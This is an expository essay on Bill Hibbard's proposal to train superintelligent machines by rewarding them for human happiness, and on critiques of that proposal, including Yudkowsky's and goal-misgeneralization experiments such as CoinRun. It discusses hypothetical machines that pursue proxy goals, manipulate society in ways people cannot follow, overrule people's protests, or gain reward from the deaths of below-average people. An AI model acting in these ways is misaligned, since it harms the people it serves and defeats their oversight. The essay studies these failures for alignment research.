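# Bill Hibbard's proposal to reward superintelligent machines for human happiness

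## The proposal and its origins

Bill Hibbard proposed that superintelligent machines, meaning machines far more intelligent than any human, should be motivated by human happiness. Hibbard, a visualization scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, set out the proposal in several texts in 2001 and 2002. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and behavior. They would then build this learned recognition into much more powerful machines as the signal that drives their learning. Those machines would learn to repeat behavior that made people happy and abandon behavior that made them unhappy, and Hibbard called the resulting attitude love.

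The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in an essay on the website Read the Sequences that Hibbard's machine would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard rejected the objection, though in 2012 he conceded an error in the design.

### Hibbard and the occasion

Hibbard made his career in scientific visualization, writing software that turns measurements and simulations into pictures. According to the biographies in ACM SIGGRAPH's *William (Bill) L. Hibbard*, he earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics (1970) and a master's in computer sciences (1974), both from the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard (2006) recalled in *My Career at SSEC* that he joined the university's Space Science and Engineering Center (SSEC) in March 1978 to program its weather-data system, McIDAS. His best-known program, Vis5D, grew out of that work in the late 1980s. It shows the output of a weather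 simulation as a moving three-dimensional scene that the user can explore in real time, and Hibbard released it under an open-source license. His later system, VisAD, is a software library that lets scientists in different places view and analyze the same data together. SSEC distributed both programs free over the Internet.

Hibbard came to artificial intelligence from outside the field. The earliest entry on the publication list of SSEC's Machine Intelligence Project dates from 2001, but he had once written an Othello program for McIDAS for fun. The program searched possible lines of play and used machine learning to weight the features of a board position. By his account, nobody at the center could beat it.

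In July 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the keynote, *The Human-Machine Merger* (2000), at SIGGRAPH, the big annual computer graphics conference. The talk prompted Hibbard (2001) to write *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the SIGGRAPH newsletter *Computer Graphics*. He reported that the talk was so popular that Kurzweil came back the next day to continue the discussion, and he took this as a sign that readers of a visualization column would accept one about machine intelligence. Hibbard had been waiting some time to write it. He told readers that since a course in 1969 he had expected machines much more intelligent than humans to have a dramatic effect on humanity.

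Hibbard was also answering the computer scientist Bill Joy, whose article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" had appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy called for a ban on intelligent robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, arguing that all three can copy themselves and so escape human control. Hibbard agreed about the danger but thought people in democratic societies would never accept a ban, because they would not give up the prospect of wealth without work. He instead wanted a law requiring intelligent machines to love all humans, modeled on safety rules for cars and household chemicals. Because he expected the machines to be built anyway, Hibbard, unlike Joy, had to say what they should be like.

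### The texts of 2001 and 2002

The proposal appears in four texts. The first is Hibbard's book draft *Götterdämmerung* (2001), subtitled "Dawn of the Human-made Gods"; the online copy is dated 7 April 2001. In the opening chapter, Hibbard argued that science has steadily shrunk the gap in human knowledge that religion fills, and that a superintelligent machine will widen it again. People will then live in close contact with a mind they understand about as well as pets understand their owners, and he predicted that they will make the machine their god. He therefore borrowed the title from Wagner's opera about the end of the Norse gods.

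The three-page column appeared the same year in *Computer Graphics*, volume 35, number 1. Hibbard presented it as a summary of the draft. It is the most useful of the four for understanding the design, because it gives the steps in order and in his own words.

Hibbard's four-page 2002 conference paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, drops the religion and makes the argument more technical. It explains more fully why such machines would be dangerous, and it offers a theory of how a machine could learn from rewards that arrive long after the behavior that earned them. Hibbard also writes that the people who teach the first machines should be "sane people with good will".

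Kluwer published Hibbard's book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, in October 2002, according to the bookseller's listing. It has the same title as the column. Hibbard had expanded the draft from sixteen chapters to twenty. One of the additions, "Brain Engineering", is about how engineers would design and build superintelligent machines, according to the chapter openings on the publisher's page. Hibbard made his boldest claim for his proposal at the start of a later chapter, where he wrote that the danger from such machines "can be eliminated" by requiring that their primary, innate emotion be unconditional love for all humans, with no emotions for their own interests.

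That same October, a summary of the book on SL4, a mailing list about the future of machine intelligence, made four points: intelligent behavior has to be learned; human happiness should reinforce it; the machines will know billions of people well; and consciousness is a kind of simulator that lets a brain process events that are not happening. Hibbard defended all four against list member James Rogers in his reply, *Re: New Singularity-relevant book* (2002). The summary is blunter than the column, calling it "suicidal" to build machines that mimic human emotions, because human emotions serve the person who has them and Hibbard wanted machines whose emotions served others.

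### The machine he expected

Hibbard reported that Kurzweil expected intelligent machines in about thirty years. Hibbard thought that too optimistic and said about a hundred. He argued from neuroscience that such machines would eventually come. Injuries to particular parts of the brain cause particular mental problems, and electrical stimulation of particular areas has mental effects. If brains did not explain minds, these correlations would be coincidences, which he called absurd, and if minds have physical explanations, people will eventually learn to build them. But someone who believes in a soul that works through the brain would expect the same correlations, and even a complete explanation of the mind would not show how long the engineering will take. His figure of a hundred years is a guess, and he did not claim to have derived it.

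In the conference paper, Hibbard concluded that the largest intelligent machines would have IQs thousands, millions or billions of times greater than human IQs. He reasoned that the highest IQ on record, about 200, is only twice the average, whereas the largest computers, trucks and ships are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the average ones. This does not work if taken literally, because IQ tests rank people against one another around an average that the testers fix at 100, so a score of 200 does not represent twice the intelligence. Hibbard seems to have recognized the problem, because he immediately offered another measure, the number of people a mind can know well. He put this number at about 200 for humans, following the biologist Deric Bownds, who had linked the large brains of early hominids to life in groups of 150 to 200. For the machines, he put it in the billions.

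This second measure shaped the rest of his proposal. Hibbard imagined the machine running on Internet servers rather than in a robot. There it could pay for itself by selling services to many customers, and it would talk constantly with all of them. He expected one such mind, or a few working closely together, because of Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of the number of people on it. Under this rule, two separate networks of *n* people are worth 2*n*² in total, but a single network of 2*n* people is worth 4*n*². Because merging doubles the total value, small networks tend to be absorbed into larger ones.

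Rogers doubted this part. He thought Hibbard had misapplied Metcalfe's law, and he expected practical limits on resources to force even a very large machine to average, so that it would represent most people only as small deviations from a typical human. Hibbard answered that human brains average crowds because they are small, and that machine brains beyond those limits would hold a detailed model of each person. His answer works only if resources grow as far as he assumed, which was the point in dispute.

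Hibbard expected the machine to bring many benefits. It would introduce people to their ideal partners and solve social problems better than "any army of social workers". It would also be a nearly infallible investor, until the stock market disappeared. By following the thoughts of billions of people and their dealings with one another, it would know in detail what economists and political scientists can only estimate with statistics. This knowledge would make the benefits possible, but it would also give the machine the "power to manipulate society in ways humans can never understand", which he called the real threat. In the book he described how people would come to depend on the machines with little need for force, because the services were too seductive to resist. The companies that ran the machines would do best when the human chief executive in effect left the decisions to the machine.

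If he was right, people could not rely on watching the machine and correcting it when it went wrong, because they would not be able to tell that it had. Any protection would have to be built into the machine from the start.

### Some terms from machine learning

The design joins two ways in which machines learn.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial, in which rewards make the behavior they follow more likely and punishments make it less likely. For example, a dog learns to sit if its owner gives it a biscuit each time it does. In a machine, the reward signal is usually a number, like the score in a video game. A program learning to play tries many moves and comes to prefer those that tend to raise the score. Hibbard mostly called rewards "emotions" or "emotional values", and some of his sentences sound odd until one knows this. He told the SL4 list that he was following Francis Crick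 and Gerald Edelman, who considered emotions essential to intelligence because they reinforce or select behavior.

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into kinds, as a mail filter sorts messages into junk and the rest. People commonly make one by supervised learning, in which they label many examples and the program adjusts itself until its labels agree with theirs. Formally, the program receives pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an input and *y* the correct label, and looks for a function *f* such that *f*(*x*) matches *y* on the examples and, with luck, on new inputs too. For Hibbard's happiness recognizer, *x* might be a picture of a face or a recording of a voice, and *y* would be "happy" or "unhappy". In the column and the conference paper he wrote only that machines would "learn to recognize" happiness. He used the technical term later, in a 2004 paper which said that supervised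 learning could create "static versions" of such abilities. Hibbard (2006) quoted that paper in a message of June 2006.

Hibbard's whole design was meant to solve the goal problem: what should people make a superintelligent machine want, and how can they make it want that? For example, a father who wants his daughter to love reading pays her a dollar for every book she finishes, and she works her way through the thinnest books in the library. She has done nothing wrong, since he chose to reward finished books because he could count them. Anyone who trains a machine by reward faces the same problem, and if the machine is much cleverer than its trainers, it will also be much better at earning the reward without doing what they wanted.

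### The proposal step by step

The column and the conference paper present only a plan, meant for engineers who would live several generations later. They contain no experiments or formulas, and Hibbard did not build any of what he proposed.

Hibbard's plan begins with what he called relatively simple machines, which learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human facial expressions, voices and body language. In the conference paper he added "other human behaviors" to the list and wrote that the task "should not be difficult". These machines don't need to be superintelligent, so engineers could build them long before the dangerous machines existed.

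Next, engineers hard-wire the finished recognizer into more complex machines as an innate, rather than learned, source of reward. Hibbard compared this to the innate human emotions about food, warmth, reproduction and danger.

The complex machine then learns how to behave by reinforcement, receiving reward when people are happy and punishment when they are unhappy. Hibbard deliberately avoided having programmers specify what it should do in particular cases, because he thought that fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics could not govern an intelligent machine. Instead, the machine would learn what makes people happy through trial, with human teachers at first. He specified that the reward must not be a single number such as average human happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother, who values each of her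 children and puts her energy where they need it.

A machine rewarded only for how people look and sound at the moment might well favor immediate pleasure over long-term happiness, so Hibbard wanted it to look ahead. He pointed out in the column that investors already used learning machines to forecast the prices of securities. A machine could likewise learn to forecast human happiness, and measures of the quality of life such as health and wealth, and use the forecasts as rewards. In the conference paper, a simulator inside the machine would do the forecasting, and the machine would use it to balance people's immediate gratification against their best long-term happiness, much as people do for themselves.

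The last part of Hibbard's design requires engineers to give the machine no values in its own interest. Such machines, he wrote, "must have no ego". Natural selection made animals and humans selfish, but a machine has no such history, so its designers can leave selfishness out. In the column, he argued that if a machine had interests of its own and they conflicted with ours, people could not sort out the effects of the conflict because they could not understand the machine's thoughts.

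## Emotions in place of laws

Hibbard's plan specifies what the machine will find rewarding and lets it learn how to behave. A more familiar way to make a machine safe is to write down what it may and may not do. The best-known such rules are the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov published in 1942. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that would break either of the other two.

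Hibbard's reasons for rejecting such laws led him to believe that people could solve the goal problem by choosing the right reward.

### The trouble with laws

Asimov later amended his laws to deal with conflicts between people, but Hibbard thought the more basic problem was that laws are always ambiguous and applying them takes judgment. For example, a robot surgeon has to cut its patients, and the First Law doesn't specify whether that counts as injuring them. Read strictly, the law would also require a robot that sees a man light a cigarette to take the cigarette away, because otherwise the robot would be letting him come to harm. Asimov based his plots on such problems. In "Runaround", the story that introduced the laws, a robot on Mercury runs in circles because its orders send it toward a danger that the Third Law requires it to avoid.

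Hibbard then asked who would judge cases under the laws. If the machines judge their own cases, they decide what the laws mean, so the laws protect nobody. He worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". If people judge, they will have to rule on the problems of minds far more intelligent than their own, and those problems will be too complex for them.

People can get around this dilemma if the gap in intelligence is modest. Human judges already rule on drug patents they could not have written, with the help of expert witnesses, and simpler machines might help them in the same way. But Hibbard expected a gap so large that nobody could follow the evidence. He proposed asking people an easier question, whether they were happy with the results. He compared his design to democracy, which trusts people to be the best judges of their own interests. If a machine redraws a city's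 bus routes, a passenger can be pleased or annoyed with her new trip to work without understanding how the machine planned it.

He also compared laws to expert systems, which are programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a fixed list of if-then rules. A medical system might contain the rule "if a patient has a fever and a stiff neck, then test for meningitis." Hibbard believed the world is too complex for any such list, and he noted that many AI researchers had turned to neural networks and other machines that learn. He expected fixed rules to fail at governing machines' behavior, as they had failed at producing intelligence.

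This comparison proves less than Hibbard wanted. An expert system has to produce the right answer in every case, whereas a law may only have to rule some answers out. Nobody could learn to drive from a speed limit, but it still stops most drivers from passing a school at 80 miles an hour. A narrow ban, such as one against a machine copying itself to other computers, might be useful even though it doesn't cover good conduct in general. His argument works better against laws meant to be a complete guide to conduct, as Asimov's were.

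Engineers have since tested Asimov's laws in a real robot. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a review, describes how Vanderelst and Winfield programmed the laws into a humanoid robot and ran experiments in which its goals conflicted with them. They gave every situation that broke a law a negative score, with the largest penalty for the First Law and the smallest for the Third. They had to code these scores carefully to make the robot choose correctly, and the review calls its sense of ethics "extremely fragile". This supports Hibbard's low opinion of laws, but it also raises a problem for his alternative. The laws worked only after the engineers turned them into scores, and the fragility came from those scores. A reward is also a score, so replacing laws with rewards would not by itself remove the fragility.

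### Emotions as the source of conduct

Hibbard argued that legal judgment is an intelligent behavior, and that people learn intelligent behavior by reinforcement. The values that reinforce behavior, which he called "emotions", must therefore come before any law. A machine that learned all its conduct and judgment from love for people would have no motive to look for loopholes.

Hibbard expected the machine to develop new emotions from its innate ones and learn to balance them, as a student does. It would need this skill when people's interests conflicted.

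Hibbard's later essay *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) gave a similar account of human ethics. Because cooperation benefits individuals, evolution gave people social emotions such as gratitude, sympathy, guilt and shame, which he considered the root of ethics. He cited a logic puzzle that most people fail in its abstract form but solve when it is reworded as a question about social obligation, such as whether everyone drinking beer in a bar is old enough. He took this as a sign that the brain has processes devoted to cooperation.

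If a machine's emotions determine its behavior, whoever sets its reward determines that behavior, so Hibbard considered the choice of reward a political matter. In his 2004 paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, he warned that without a political process, machines would have the values of the organizations that built them. Corporations' machines would value profits, and governments' machines would value political and military power. He still wanted laws, but for the engineers rather than the machines.

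### Is intelligence reinforcement learning?

The argument depends on Hibbard's claim that intelligence comes from reinforcement. In the 2004 paper, he pointed out that neuroscientists had identified reinforcement learning algorithms in the brains of mammals. He also credited such learning with enabling humans, who evolved in the tropics, to find food and warmth in the Arctic. He relied most on *What Is Thought?*, a 2004 book by the AI researcher Eric Baum. In a passage Hibbard quoted, Baum says evolution produces creatures that are "essentially reinforcement learners" with a built-in reward system. They avoid pain, eat when hungry but not when full, want their parents' approval, and try to stop whatever is making their child cry.

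In June 2006, Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure. It compared Hibbard's happiness recognizer to a neural network that had learned the wrong lesson from its examples. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm. Hibbard described reinforcement learning as "simply a framework" that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and in a message to Yudkowsky he called it "a formal problem statement or paradigm".

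In the usual notation, the problem is to find behavior that makes the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

as large as possible. Here *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on, while γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The formula leaves open how a learner should find the behavior. Hibbard was happy to leave it open as well, because he did not know how brains do it. As he saw it, human brains solve the problem with very complex algorithms that nobody has yet discovered, and this shows that the framework is adequate for intelligence.

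Hibbard applied the framework widely. He included evolution, because the survival and reproduction of organisms reinforce the mutations they carry, and the scientific method, because successful predictions reinforce theories.

Yudkowsky disagreed. He wrote that what he would call reinforcement learning was not adequate for intelligence, and predicted that if he named something else that intelligence needs, Hibbard would say it was already part of reinforcement learning. He also thought Baum's book was really about Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Hibbard, who later put the exchange online, answered that Baum had devoted a chapter to reinforcement learning and had used Occam's razor to choose between kinds of algorithms for it.

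These descriptions of the book are compatible. A learner needs a measure of success, which the reward provides, and a way to apply old lessons to new cases, which a preference for simple explanations can provide. Yudkowsky never said what he thought was missing, so his denial remained an assertion. He wrote that a model of intelligence is very difficult to explain and that he had other work to do.

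Yudkowsky was right to worry about the breadth of the claim, though. In an earlier message from the exchange that Hibbard posted, he joked that by the same standard he could claim that "all you need for Friendly AI is a computer program", and leave the choice of program as an implementation issue. "Friendly AI" was his name for AI that is safe for people. If natural selection, laboratory science and every algorithm anyone may ever invent all count as reinforcement learning, then the claim that intelligence is reinforcement learning means little more than that intelligent things improve at whatever gets them a good score. This is probably true, but it rules out hardly anything that a scientist might discover about brains, and it does not help anyone predict what a particular machine will do.

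Hibbard needed such a prediction because he wanted to conclude that a machine rewarded for human happiness would work for human happiness. Whether it would depends partly on the algorithm, which he had not specified.

### What a reward teaches

Evolution, one of Hibbard's own examples, shows the difficulty. Hibbard says it reinforces survival and reproduction, but Baum's description of what creatures want includes avoiding pain, eating and pleasing their parents, and does not include having as many descendants as possible. Langosco, Koch and colleagues observe in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that people tend to care more about things like food and love than about the number of their descendants. Reinforcement favors whatever behavior earns the reward under the conditions where learning takes place. Several different goals may produce that behavior, and the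 learner can end up with any of them.

The researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization" for when an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They demonstrated it with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and must dodge monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. They trained neural networks to play, rewarding them only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

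Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and compared the agent with a crude player that just moved right, sometimes jumping. They trained their agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right, and then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for the crude player. This small advantage may have come only from being better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

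The trainers wanted an agent that went after coins, and they correctly specified a reward for getting the coin. But in every training run, the agent either got the coin and reached the right-hand end or did neither. Its experience therefore gave it no reason to prefer getting the coin to reaching the right-hand end, and it learned to go to the right.

The same could happen to Hibbard's machine even if its happiness recognizer never made a mistake. Suppose that in its early years its human teachers are happy whenever it does what they ask. A machine that has learned to obey its teachers would then behave the same way, and earn the same rewards, as one that has learned to make people happy. People would see the difference only later, perhaps when a teacher asked for something that would make other people miserable.

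Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment with keys and chests, which bears on the new emotions that Hibbard expected his machine to develop. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. The researchers then reversed the proportions. The agent had learned to value keys as a means of opening chests, and it routinely collected all of them before it opened the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless.

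This kind of failure can be easy to prevent when one knows what to vary. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Prevention was harder in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always somewhere near the top right corner. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear in training was quite large.

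The researchers knew they had to separate the coin from the right-hand end of the level. Human happiness goes along with many other things, and nobody has a list of the ones that would have to be separated from it. Engineers also could not easily train a machine on situations that only a much more powerful machine would bring about.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid giving the agent any further rewards. Their method let the agent explore 50 of the altered levels and form two guesses about what its reward had been for. A person then looked at two pictures and chose the one that showed the right goal. After more training on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, against 65.42% for a version that pursued both guesses at once without human input. The method is proprietary, so readers cannot check how it produces the guesses. It also needs a person to make that one choice,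 whereas Hibbard had hoped that people would not have to judge the machine's conduct.

Hibbard could fairly reply that the rewards had stopped in these tests, while his machine would be rewarded and punished for as long as it ran. An agent that kept learning would presumably discover that it gains nothing by going to the right-hand wall. This is an advantage of building the reward into the machine, and it would be enough if the machine's mistakes were always small. But a machine as powerful as Hibbard expected might do great damage before people's unhappiness corrected it.

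These agents were also small networks playing simple games, and the experiments are a few years old. They show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from the right reward, but not how likely this is in a superintelligent machine. In the book, Hibbard wrote that the danger could be eliminated, but by 2006 he said that no proof of permanent safety was possible and that a design "more likely" to be friendly was about the best that could be achieved. He added that effective reinforcement learning tends to use "inspired, crazy ideas", which makes it hard to guarantee what the learner will do.

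### Does the ambiguity come back?

Hibbard rejected Asimov's laws because words like "injure" are ambiguous. "Happiness" is ambiguous too, since it can mean a pleasant afternoon or a satisfying life. And what makes one person happy may make another unhappy, which is the same problem that made Asimov amend his laws.

Hibbard answered that the machine would learn what the word means the way people do. Children learn which animals are dogs without a definition, because other people correct their mistakes. Hibbard argued that humans constantly rely on such agreement, and that it is good enough for them to know what they mean by their words. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". He accepted that some cases would be unclear and that there would be minor disagreements, and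 claimed only that the machine would follow the consensus where there was one.

Yudkowsky did not doubt that such a machine could tell any two pictures apart. But he wrote, in the message of 12 June that Hibbard posted, that the way people would like to classify a picture is not a property of the picture. The machine has to get that information from somewhere else, however intelligent it is. Hibbard's answer was to reward the machine for agreeing with people. This supplies the missing information, but it also makes the meaning of "happiness" depend on a second reward, from which an agent can also learn the wrong lesson.

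If a machine can learn the meaning of "happiness" from consensus, it ought to be able to learn "injure" the same way, since people agree about most injuries just as they agree about most smiles. It could then apply the First Law about as well as a sensible person would. So the ambiguity of words does not give Hibbard a reason to prefer emotions to laws. His argument about motive is better. A machine that wants only our happiness will not look for loopholes in a law, as a machine that wants something else would.

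Even then, the machine might look for shortcuts that satisfy the wording of its reward but not its purpose. Hibbard himself warned that a machine trying to raise average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. He responded as a legislator would, by changing the wording of the reward. In the 2004 paper, he wrote that an educated and involved public should settle the details of the reward through a political process. People would still have to argue about the wording, but they would do so when they designed the machine, which would then apply the result to particular cases.

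## Human happiness as the value to be served

Hibbard chose human happiness as the machine's reward because it leaves the judging to people, which is also the reason behind his comparison with democracy. In his 2005 essay, he considered the alternative of a complex formula for measuring well-being. Whoever wrote such a formula would be deciding for everyone else how much a long life is worth compared with an exciting one. Hibbard preferred to let people express their well-being through their happiness because this "best values human freedom".

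A smile differs from a vote because people vote on purpose, and they sometimes vote for things they expect to make them less happy, such as a tax that pays for the care of strangers. Robin Lee Powell, a member of the SL4 list, raised a similar objection in June 2006. Powell cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine would act only on what makes them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is a very important part of how they express their emotions, and that they also express emotions through the whole way they live.

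On this account, the machine would treat a person's protest only as evidence about his happiness. It would go ahead if it predicted that he would soon be glad it had ignored him. In an election, by contrast, a voter's choice still counts even if everyone can see that she would come to like the other candidate.

Hibbard doubted that people know how to become happy. In the 2005 essay he cited the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's "paradox of hedonism", that people who strive for immediate pleasure do not find happiness, while people with a purpose beyond their own pleasure do. He attributed this partly to people's inaccurate ideas about what causes their long-term happiness. His doubt is consistent with the democratic argument if people can tell whether they are happy but not what would make them happy. The machine would then be more like a doctor treating a patient than an elected government, and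 Hibbard's reward does not require it to ask for the patient's consent.

### Four meanings of happiness

Hibbard used the word "happiness" loosely, and his texts run together four things that a machine might serve.

Displayed happiness is what other people can see and hear, such as a smile or a laugh. Felt happiness is the experience itself, which is presumably what Hibbard meant when he wrote that the machine would receive reward "when we are happy". Quality of life consists of conditions that others can measure, such as the health and wealth that he wanted the machine to forecast. Life satisfaction, which he had made the target by 2005, is a person's long-term judgment that their life is going well.

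Smiles, pleasant feelings, health and wealth, and satisfaction with one's life often don't go together. A waiter may smile all evening at rude customers while feeling wretched. A woman training as a surgeon may be tired and anxious most days but unwilling to swap her life for any other. A rich, healthy man may think he has wasted his life. A machine rewarded for smiles would have no reason to change the waiter's job. One rewarded for pleasant feelings might talk the surgeon out of her training, and one rewarded for health and wealth would count the rich man's life as a success.

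Adding health and wealth as separate rewards causes further problems. A mountaineer's hobby makes her happy but endangers her health, so the engineers would have to decide how much happiness is worth a given risk of serious injury. That would bring back the kind of formula Hibbard later wanted to avoid. A machine rewarded for wealth itself could also keep making rich people richer long after the extra money had stopped doing them much good. In 2005, Hibbard cited research showing that happiness, particularly long-term happiness, rises less and less as wealth grows.

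Life satisfaction fits the democratic argument best, because each person judges their own life. But when Powell pressed him on what he meant by it, Hibbard described how other people recognize it. They see it in people who are physically and socially active, and who have love, meaningful work and intelligent conversation in their lives. A hermit who is content to live alone and grow vegetables has hardly any of these. If his own judgment counts, the machine should leave him alone, but if it follows Hibbard's list, it should find him work and company. Hibbard could have answered that people can recognize a contented hermit, but the machine would still be following their opinion of his life, and Hibbard had chosen happiness so that people could judge for themselves.

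### Is happiness all that people value?

The best-known argument that people value more than happiness comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone who plugged in would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, but she would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would not plug in for life, because we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and we want to be a certain kind of person.

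Hibbard's move from pleasure to life satisfaction does not answer this objection. The woman in the tank feels happy and is satisfied with her life, because she believes that she wrote the novel. His list of what people recognize as satisfaction handles her case better, since anyone standing beside the tank can see that she has no real work or friends. But those people would be overruling her judgment of her own life.

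Nozick's argument is not conclusive, because people might refuse to plug in partly out of attachment to the life they already have. When philosophers later asked people to imagine learning that their present life is the simulation, many said they would stay in it. This makes it less clear how much people value reality for its own sake. It does not help Hibbard much, because some people would still refuse to plug in, and a machine that served only their happiness would have a reason to plug them in anyway.

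Powell thought that rewarding a machine for human happiness was not enough, however Hibbard amended the proposal, because people have complex moral systems. Hibbard replied that those systems develop from motives such as sympathy and liking as people deal with one another, and that his machine would develop one too because it would have an extreme form of both motives. He added that as he got older, he saw the most moral parts of himself and others as driven by concern for other people's happiness. But he allowed that the machine might need other motives.

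Sympathy explains a good deal of morality, but perhaps not the duty to keep a promise to someone who has died. If a son promised his dying father to keep the family farm, many people would think he had some duty to do so, even though his father could no longer be pleased or disappointed. A machine rewarded only for human happiness would evaluate selling the farm by its effect on the living.

### Love, and the mother of several children

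In the column, Hibbard defined love as wanting people "to be happy and prosper". He knew this left out part of the ordinary meaning, because people usually want to be with those they love. He thought giving a machine that desire could be dangerous, since people sometimes want to be alone. On his slide *What is This Thing Called Love?*, the list of things the machine should do includes leaving us alone when we want.

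Hibbard suggested rewarding the machine when people want to be with it, so that it would try to attract their company without forcing itself on them. This seems risky because the machine would then have a reason to make itself hard to do without, and someone with plenty of good friends might want it less.

Hibbard modeled this love on a mother's love for her children, which illustrates what he disliked about averages. Suppose a mother has a healthy son and a daughter with severe asthma. She loves both children but spends more nights at her daughter's bedside. If her daughter died, the average health of her children would improve, but she would be horrified if anyone called that a gain.

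Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has since proposed giving AI a "maternal instinct". WORLD's *AI is not your mom* quotes him as saying that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Hibbard was interested instead in how a mother divides her care among several children.

The comparison to a mother fits awkwardly with democracy. Mothers do not treat small children as the best judges of their own interests, and a mother will stop a four-year-old from playing in the road even if he protests. Hibbard expected the gap in intelligence between the machine and adults to be larger than the gap between adults and children. If the machine loved people as a mother does, it might often overrule them, and rewarding it for their long-term happiness would encourage it to do so.

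### The trouble with an average

Suppose the machine scores happiness on a scale from −1 to 1, and that there are only three people: Ann at 0.9, Ben at 0.6 and Carla at 0.1. Their average is

(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.53.

If Carla dies, the average for Ann and Ben is 0.75, so a machine rewarded for average happiness gains by her death. Ben is now below the average, and if he dies too, it rises to 0.9. In general, if *n* people have an average of *M*, the death of someone with a score of *h* changes the average by

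(*M* − *h*) / (*n* − 1).

This is positive for anyone below the average. Hibbard warned that the machine might cause the deaths of unhappy people, but the danger extends to happy people who are below the average, such as Carla, who was slightly happy, and Ben, who was doing quite well.

In his 2001 and 2002 texts, Hibbard rejected the average without giving a formula to replace it. Reinforcement learning normally needs such a formula. A reader of *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, a conversation between Hibbard and Muehlhauser, the head of a nonprofit that studied AI safety, commented that reinforcement learning by definition uses a single number as its reward. The reader added that animals don't really work like that, because they have many pain sensors whose signals never combine.

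Hibbard's machine could keep a separate score for each person, but those scores alone would not determine what it should do. Suppose it can build either a concert hall that would delight Ann or a clinic that would help Carla a little. To choose, it needs some way to compare Ann's gain with Carla's, and engineers usually provide one by combining the scores into one number. Hibbard came to accept this, writing in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008) of combining the happiness of many minds "into a single reinforcement value".

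### His rules for combining people

Hibbard proposed in the 2005 essay that the machine should count people who have died at the maximally unhappy value. Hibbard repeated this in June 2006, in a list of conditions he sent to Yudkowsky. With Carla dead and counted at −1, the average becomes

(0.9 + 0.6 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.17,

so the machine loses heavily by her death. Under this rule, no death can raise the average by itself. The rule works, but it is crude. A dying woman in terrible pain might score −0.95, and the machine would have a reason to keep her alive even if she begged it to stop. Hibbard recognized that people disagree about euthanasia and said that a political process would have to settle such questions.

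His list also required that the machine not gain reward merely because the number of people changed. This rules out adding up everyone's happiness, because a fourth person with a score of 0.1 would raise the total from 1.6 to 1.7, and the machine could get more reward by filling the world with people who were barely happy. He gave averaging as an example of a method that satisfies the rule. He had rejected averaging in 2001, but counting the dead removed his original objection.

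Births are still a problem. If all three people are alive, the birth of a child who will score 0.9 raises the average from 0.53 to about 0.63, while the birth of a child who will score 0.3 lowers it to about 0.48. The machine gains no reward simply from there being more people, but it has a reason to discourage the birth of a child who would be happy and harm nobody, just because others are happier.

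Counting the dead can reverse this. After Carla's death pulls the average down to 0.17, the child who will score 0.3 raises it to 0.20. If the dead stay in the calculation forever, the average will sink toward −1 as they accumulate, and almost any birth will raise it until the child dies. Whether the machine encouraged people to have children would then depend on how far ahead it looked. Hibbard did not specify how long the dead should count.

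### Helping the unhappiest

Hibbard wanted the machine to put its effort where it was needed, as a mother does, and he tried two ways of achieving this. In 2005 he drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people who did not know their own place in society would want its wealth distributed to help the worst off most. Hibbard applied this to happiness, so that the machine would try to maximize the happiness of the least happy people. He noticed that if someone was inconsolably unhappy, the machine might fail to serve anyone else, but he hoped that a superintelligent machine would be able to console anybody.

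In the same essay, however, Hibbard counted the dead as maximally unhappy, and the machine could not make them happier. Taken literally, the two rules together make the reward useless, because after the first death the lowest score stays at −1 whatever the machine does for the living. If the machine ignores the dead, the original problem returns, since Carla's death would raise the lowest score from 0.1 to 0.6.

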